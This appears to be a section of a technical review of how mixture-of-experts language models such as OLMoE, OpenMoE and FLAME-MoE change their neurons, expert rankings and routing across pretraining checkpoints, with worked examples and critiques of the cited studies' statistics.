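Even if every token kept the same experts from one checkpoint to the next, the model could still change a great deal. An expert might process the same tokens differently, or the router might give it more or less weight. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from OLMoE, and the most detailed evidence is about the neurons inside its experts.

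### Neurons inside the experts

Each OLMoE expert contains 1,024 neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the token's vector and multiplies its own output vector by that number. The expert's output is the sum of the 1,024 resulting vectors.

Zhou and colleagues score each neuron by how much it contributes to the layer's output over a whole text:

$$I_i^e = \lVert w_i^e \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \left(p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right)^2}$$

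Here $w_i^e$ is the output vector of neuron *i* in expert *e*, and the bars stand for its length. For each token *t*, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $p^e(t)$ is the expert's routing weight, which is zero if the token isn't routed to that expert. Suppose the output vector has length 2 and the expert receives two tokens, one with a weight of 0.3 and an activation of 2, the other with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 4. The products are 0.6 and 0.4, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.72. Multiplying by the length gives the neuron a score of about 1.44.

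Neurons with high scores matter to the finished models. When Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons that scored highest on code from a fine-tuned OLMoE, its result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 37% to zero. Removing a random 10% lowered it to 21%. They didn't repeat this test on earlier checkpoints.

To follow the scores through pretraining, they compared each checkpoint with the next. For every layer and each of their eleven groups of text, they ranked all the layer's neurons by score at both checkpoints and calculated the rank correlation. They then added up the scores within each expert and ranked and correlated the experts in the same way. This gave 5,808 comparisons for OLMoE and 264 for OpenMoE.

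| | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of neighbouring checkpoints | 33 | 6 |
| Neuron ranking, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Expert ranking, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Comparisons in which experts were steadier | 99% | 76% |
| Neuron ranking, first to last checkpoint (mean) | 0.337 | 0.450 |
| Expert ranking, first to last checkpoint (mean) | 0.433 | 0.526 |
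| Expert ranking by load, first to last checkpoint (mean) | 0.543 | 0.190 |

Experts keep their order better than neurons do between neighbouring checkpoints. The difference is clear in OLMoE but less clear in OpenMoE, where a tenth of the expert correlations are below 0.60. OpenMoE's mean correlations, rather than its medians, are 0.842 for experts and 0.810 for neurons.

Experts appear much less stable over the whole of pretraining. In OLMoE, their ranking by summed importance correlates at only 0.433 over that span, not far above the 0.337 for neurons. Zhou and colleagues' description of expert-level patterns as stable therefore fits only the short intervals.

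OpenMoE's ranking of experts by load changes even more than its neuron ranking. This is surprising because Xue and colleagues concluded that OpenMoE's routing hardly changes after an early stage. But when experts have similar loads, a few tokens can reorder them, and OpenMoE's capacity limits cap the load on the busiest experts. The training recipe also changed partway through. A correlation of 0.190 therefore doesn't mean that most tokens changed experts, though it is hard to call the load ranking stable.

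OLMoE's neurons seem to settle eventually. During the second stage of training for the January 2025 version, when the learning rate falls to zero, neuron rankings from checkpoints 80 billion tokens apart had a correlation of 0.986. The average for neighbouring checkpoints in the main stage was 0.933, but these were about 150 billion tokens apart, and the longer interval probably explains part of the difference.

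### Why sums can look steadier

Adding up neuron scores can by itself make experts look steadier than neurons. Suppose each neuron's score has two parts, one shared with the rest of its expert and one of its own. The shared part might come from the number of tokens the expert receives. Suppose also that the shared part accounts for a tenth of the variance and never changes, while the neurons' own parts correlate at 0.5 between two checkpoints.

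The correlation for single neurons is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. When we add up 1,024 neurons, their own parts mostly cancel out while the shared part adds up, so the correlation between the expert totals is above 0.99 even though the neurons have changed a lot. We should therefore expect a gap between the two levels whenever an expert's neurons have something steady in common.

The real totals may also be steady because a few high-scoring neurons can make up most of an expert's total. The neuron ranking, however, counts every neuron equally, including thousands whose contributions are tiny and easily change order.

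One could test this by dividing a layer's neurons into random groups of 1,024 and comparing the group totals. In the toy example, the random groups would correlate at about 0.55, like single neurons. If real random groups came close to 0.99, the steadiness would have little to do with experts. Zhou and colleagues report many further checks in their appendix, but not this one.

### Neuron changes at steady load

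A neuron's score also depends on routing, because neurons usually score higher in an expert that receives more tokens. To separate neuron changes from routing changes, Zhou and colleagues looked for cases where neuron rankings changed but expert loads barely did. Each case compares two neighbouring checkpoints for one layer and one group of text. A case counted only if at most 5% of the load shifted between experts and the neuron correlation was below 0.90, both in the full selection text and in each half of it.

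OLMoE had 240 such cases and OpenMoE had 27. On new text, 209 of the OLMoE cases and 22 of the OpenMoE cases met both conditions again, so most were not due to the particular documents chosen. 197 and 20 of them, respectively, met both conditions in each half of the new text.

These 240 cases are fewer than half of the large neuron changes, since about 580 of the OLMoE comparisons had neuron correlations below 0.89 on the new text. In the others, the load often changed as well, or the pattern wasn't consistent enough across the selection text.

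The bigger weakness is that an expert's load can stay steady while its assignments change, even when load is calculated separately for each group of text, as it was here. Suppose an expert stops receiving closing brackets in code and starts receiving the same number of variable names. Its load on code is unchanged, but its bracket neurons become less important as other neurons become more so. The appendix doesn't check for changes of this kind.

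#### Changes within experts and between them

Zhou and colleagues also split each change in importance into two parts. A neuron's share of its layer's importance is the expert's share of the layer, *m*, times the neuron's share of the expert, *q*. The change in this product is:

$$\Delta(mq) = \bar{q}\,\Delta m + \bar{m}\,\Delta q$$

The bars mean averages over the two checkpoints. If *m* rises from 2% to 3% and *q* from 10% to 20%, the neuron's share of the layer rises by 0.4 percentage points. Of this, 0.15 points come from the whole expert becoming more important and 0.25 from the neuron becoming more important relative to others in the same expert.

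The change within experts was larger than the change between experts in all 267 cases. It made up a median of 78% of their combined size in OLMoE and 65% in OpenMoE. But the cases were selected for steady loads and changing neurons, so changes between experts were likely to be small. Measuring both in all the comparisons, including those with larger shifts in load, would be more informative.

Some of the measured change must be sampling noise, because the neurons' scores depend on the text. In OLMoE, a neuron's share of its layer changed in the same direction on both texts 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from noise alone. For the largest 1% of changes, the figure was 89%. So at least the large changes mostly reflect changes in the model.

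#### Different neurons, equally specialised

Another check in the appendix shows how a summary statistic can stay constant while the neurons it summarizes change. At each checkpoint, Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25% of neurons for each subject and format. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, the sets from two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 71%, and those from different kinds overlapped by 21%. The gap stayed at 48 to 50 percentage points throughout pretraining.

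At least on this measure, OLMoE was therefore about as specialised by kind of text after 20 billion tokens as after 5 trillion. But the neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints have a correlation of only 0.337, so many of the neurons in these sets must be different. Measuring only the amount of specialisation could easily miss this change inside the experts.

### Routes within a subject

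Neuron scores describe one layer at a time, but Li and colleagues studied routes through the whole model. They wanted to know whether OLMoE shows grokking, in which a model's test performance improves long after its training loss levels off. They used ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, and 10,000 training passages in each of four subjects: mathematics, code, commonsense (represented by books) and organic chemistry.

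They call a passage memorised once its loss is below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value at every later checkpoint. They set the threshold for each subject so that 20% to 25% of passages met the definition before the last checkpoint. The trends described below therefore come mainly from passages that OLMoE predicts well and whose loss is steady, which may not be typical of the training data.

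"Memorised" is also a loose term here, because OLMoE was trained on most passages only once, and its loss on a passage can level off before it has been trained on that passage. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute such cases to the model combining what it has learned from other text.

#### Two measures of a route

Their first measure is the average edit distance between the routes of different passages. The second, pathway consistency, compares neighbouring layers for one passage. For each layer, they average the rows of the router matrix, giving more weight to experts with higher routing weights for that passage. This produces one vector per layer, $e_\ell$. With *L* layers, the measure is:

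$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\frac{\cos(e_\ell, e_{\ell+1})}{\max_\ell \cos(e_\ell, e_{\ell+1})}$$

A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so *C* is low when neighbouring layers have similar vectors.

The paper explains that a lower value means a more consistent route, despite the measure's name. Yet it also reports that consistency increases during training and correlates positively with test accuracy. Either the sign was reversed or routes became less consistent as the model improved.

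Pathway consistency may also partly reflect changes that don't affect routing. The rows of OLMoE's routers probably share a large component that has no effect on which experts are chosen. This component is included in $e_\ell$, so a change in it can alter *C* a lot. The edit distance is easier to interpret.

#### What happened after the loss levelled off

Edit distance rose at first, then fell after the loss on the passages had levelled off. It fell most steeply in the early layers and less in later ones, but rose in the last layer. Li and colleagues interpret this as early layers developing shared ways to process related text while the last layer becomes more varied.

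Averaged over all four subjects, the distance changes modestly, staying roughly between 525 and 555 edits, a range of about 5%. The paper describes routes early in training as "nearly identical", which is hard to reconcile with distances of around 500 edits.

Distances between mathematics and code passages rose and fell without a clear trend. A general change, such as more even expert loads, should have affected these distances as well as those within each subject. The lack of a trend therefore suggests that routes within a subject became more alike for reasons specific to that subject.

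This fits with early saturation, because saturation was never complete. 40% of the way through training, about a fifth of expert choices in OLMoE's most settled layers still differed from the final ones, which is more than enough to allow a 5% change in distance. The early layers, where distances fell most, were also slower to saturate. Routes also depend on routing weights, so they can change even for tokens that keep all eight experts.

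Li and colleagues also compared the overall size of different sets of parameters across checkpoints. It settled fastest for the router, slower for attention, and slowest for the experts. This agrees with the neuron study, but size is a crude measure because a set of parameters can change completely while its overall size stays the same.

### Do the routes predict test performance?

Li and colleagues argue that their measures can be used to monitor how well a model generalises during pretraining, without running any tests. They lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, measured its accuracy on a benchmark in each subject, and compared the results with the route measures. Edit distance correlated with accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 and pathway consistency at 0.92 to 0.99. Training loss was a much worse indicator, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.79.

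These correlations use very few checkpoints, possibly as few as four for some results. Li and colleagues included only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Several of the rank correlations are exactly 0.9487, which is the value four checkpoints give when the two orders agree except for one tie.

Even with more points, any two quantities that move steadily during training will correlate strongly. Accuracy rose over the chosen checkpoints, so the training step number would probably correlate with it about as well as edit distance does. To be useful as a monitor, edit distance would have to provide information that the step number can't, such as which of two runs will do better on tests after the same amount of training.

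They repeated the analysis on nanoMoE, a 55-million-parameter model they trained on about 25 billion tokens. Edit distance again fell after the loss had levelled off and correlated strongly with accuracy on four benchmarks. The paper reports ten checkpoints, but all the rank correlations are multiples of 0.1, as one would expect with five. Seeing the fall in edit distance in a second model makes it more credible, but the new correlations add little evidence for a link with benchmark accuracy.

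Li and colleagues also measured the delay between memorising and generalising. They grouped training passages by when their loss settled and test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly for good, then paired the groups with the most similar text. In four mathematics pairs, the questions settled 120,000 to 485,000 steps after the passages, and the delay was longer for passages that settled later.

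Those delays don't show that memorising the passages led to the correct answers, because solving a mathematics problem may simply be harder than predicting the next token of a web page about mathematics. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't show this either. It links simpler routing to better generalisation in a one-layer model with a fixed router, whereas OLMoE's router keeps training.

### Token preferences and expert pairs in FLAME-MoE

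Across FLAME-MoE's checkpoints, there are finer changes in how strongly experts are tied to particular tokens and to one another. Kang and colleagues measured an expert's tie to a token with a specialisation score, the share of the token's occurrences that go to that expert. If "Tuesday" appears 100 times and expert 5 receives it 80 times, expert 5's score for "Tuesday" is 80%.

In the last layer of the largest model, most experts' scores for their top two final tokens rose over training. Some experts specialised early, while others' scores rose gradually or fluctuated.

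Part of this rise comes from choosing the tokens at the end of training. Suppose an expert receives 80% of the occurrences of "Monday" and 50% of those of "Tuesday" early in training, and the figures are reversed at the end. The expert's top token at the end is "Tuesday", whose share has risen from 50% to 80%, although the expert is no more specialised overall. Choosing the top token at the early checkpoint would instead give "Monday", whose share has fallen by the same amount.

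Even if scores drifted at random, the tokens with the highest final scores would tend to have had lower scores earlier. A fairer test would also follow the top tokens from an early checkpoint, or pick each checkpoint's top two tokens using half of the text and measure their scores on the other half. Rare tokens also need care, because a token that appears only once scores either 0% or 100% for every expert.

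#### Experts chosen together

The other measure, co-activation, is the share of one expert's tokens that also go to another expert, so it depends on the direction. If expert 3 receives 100 tokens, expert 8 receives 400, and 80 go to both, the score is 80% from expert 3 to expert 8 and 20% from expert 8 to expert 3.

Kang and colleagues found that in layer 18, the last layer, the highest score for any pair of experts rose from 0.51 after 10% of training to 0.70 at the end. If FLAME-MoE's router chose six experts at random, a typical score would be about 0.08. The highest score at the end of training was lower in the shallower layers, at 0.50 in layer 12, 0.39 in layer 6 and 0.38 in layer 2. Scores in those layers also changed less during training. Most pairs had low scores throughout.

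Layer 18 should be among the layers that settle fastest, since deeper layers in FLAME-MoE generally saturate sooner. But the highest score for a pair of experts can rise a lot with little effect on saturation. Suppose the same pair has the highest score both times, and the first expert receives an average share of tokens, about 9%. For the score to rise from 0.51 to 0.70, the second expert must also receive another 19% of the first expert's tokens, which is less than 2% of all tokens in the layer. Each of those tokens changes one of its six experts, so only about 0.3% of the layer's assignments need to change.

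The peak is also the highest of roughly 4,000 scores, and the top-scoring pair may differ between early training and the end, so we can't tell from the two peaks whether experts in general became more closely linked. The average of the 50 highest scores would be less sensitive to a single pair, and following the same pairs through all ten checkpoints would show which links had grown.

### When the training data change

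Gopinath and colleagues trained a small English–German model whose routing could change late in training because it started learning German halfway through. The model has 86 million parameters and four expert layers, each with eight experts, of which three process each token. It trained only on English for the first eight epochs, or rounds of training. German then made up 20% of the data in the ninth epoch and about half by the end.

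This schedule makes any change after epoch 8 difficult to interpret. If the mutual information between routing and word category fell from then on while entropy rose, the cause could be the addition of German or further training. Half of the probe text is also German, so until epoch 8, measurements on the full set include a language the model had not yet trained on. Separate results for English and a third run that continued with English alone would help.

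A comparison model trained with German mixed in from the start performed about as well as the model that started with English, but its routing separated the word categories much more strongly in the fifth layer. At the end of training, its mutual information in that layer was 0.260, more than twice the other model's 0.115. Their perplexities were 117 and 111.

But when Gopinath and colleagues repeated both runs from different random starting values, the figures were 0.113 and 0.089. The same training recipe produced 0.260 in one run and 0.113 in the other, a larger difference than either pair showed between recipes. In the first mixed run, routing separated the categories much better in English than in German, and in the second it was the reverse. In both repeats, they found that starting with English made the two languages more balanced.

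Their mutual information also uses the router's probabilities for all eight experts, before the router selects three, so it can rise or fall without any token changing experts. Determining whether tokens moved when this measure changes late in training would require comparing the chosen experts.

### What a stable trace says about an earlier expert

Expert 37 in layer 7 of the finished OLMoE is the top-ranked expert for "Tuesday" and other calendar words. Suppose traces showed that it was already their top-ranked expert at step 5,000 and at every later checkpoint. We could then conclude that the expert had probably trained on those words for most of the run, and that the router already grouped them together early on. But we still wouldn't know whether the expert did the same thing with those words at step 5,000 as it does in the finished model.

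The neuron study gives reason to doubt that an expert's function stays the same after expert assignments have settled, but it doesn't prove that the function changes. If two neurons in an expert exchanged all their weights, their scores would swap but the expert's output would stay the same. Training is unlikely to produce an exact swap, but one neuron can take over part of another's function. A change in neuron rankings may therefore make the change in what the expert does look larger than it is.

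The ranking can also miss changes, because the score uses only the length of a neuron's output vector. If the vector changed direction but not length, the neuron would add something quite different to the token's vector and still have the same score.

Comparing an expert's output vectors at the two checkpoints doesn't fully solve this, because the way the model represents text may also have changed. Putting the early expert into the finished model has the same problem. If the expert works there, the two versions probably do similar things, but if it fails, it may only be mismatched with the layers around it.

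A better test is to remove the expert at each checkpoint and measure how much worse the predictions become for each token in the probe text. These changes can be compared across checkpoints even if the model's internal representations have changed. If removing expert 37 at step 5,000 mainly damaged predictions around calendar words, as expected in the finished model, that would be good evidence that the expert already had a similar function. If the damage was spread over all kinds of text or was close to zero, the expert received calendar words before it developed a special role in processing them.
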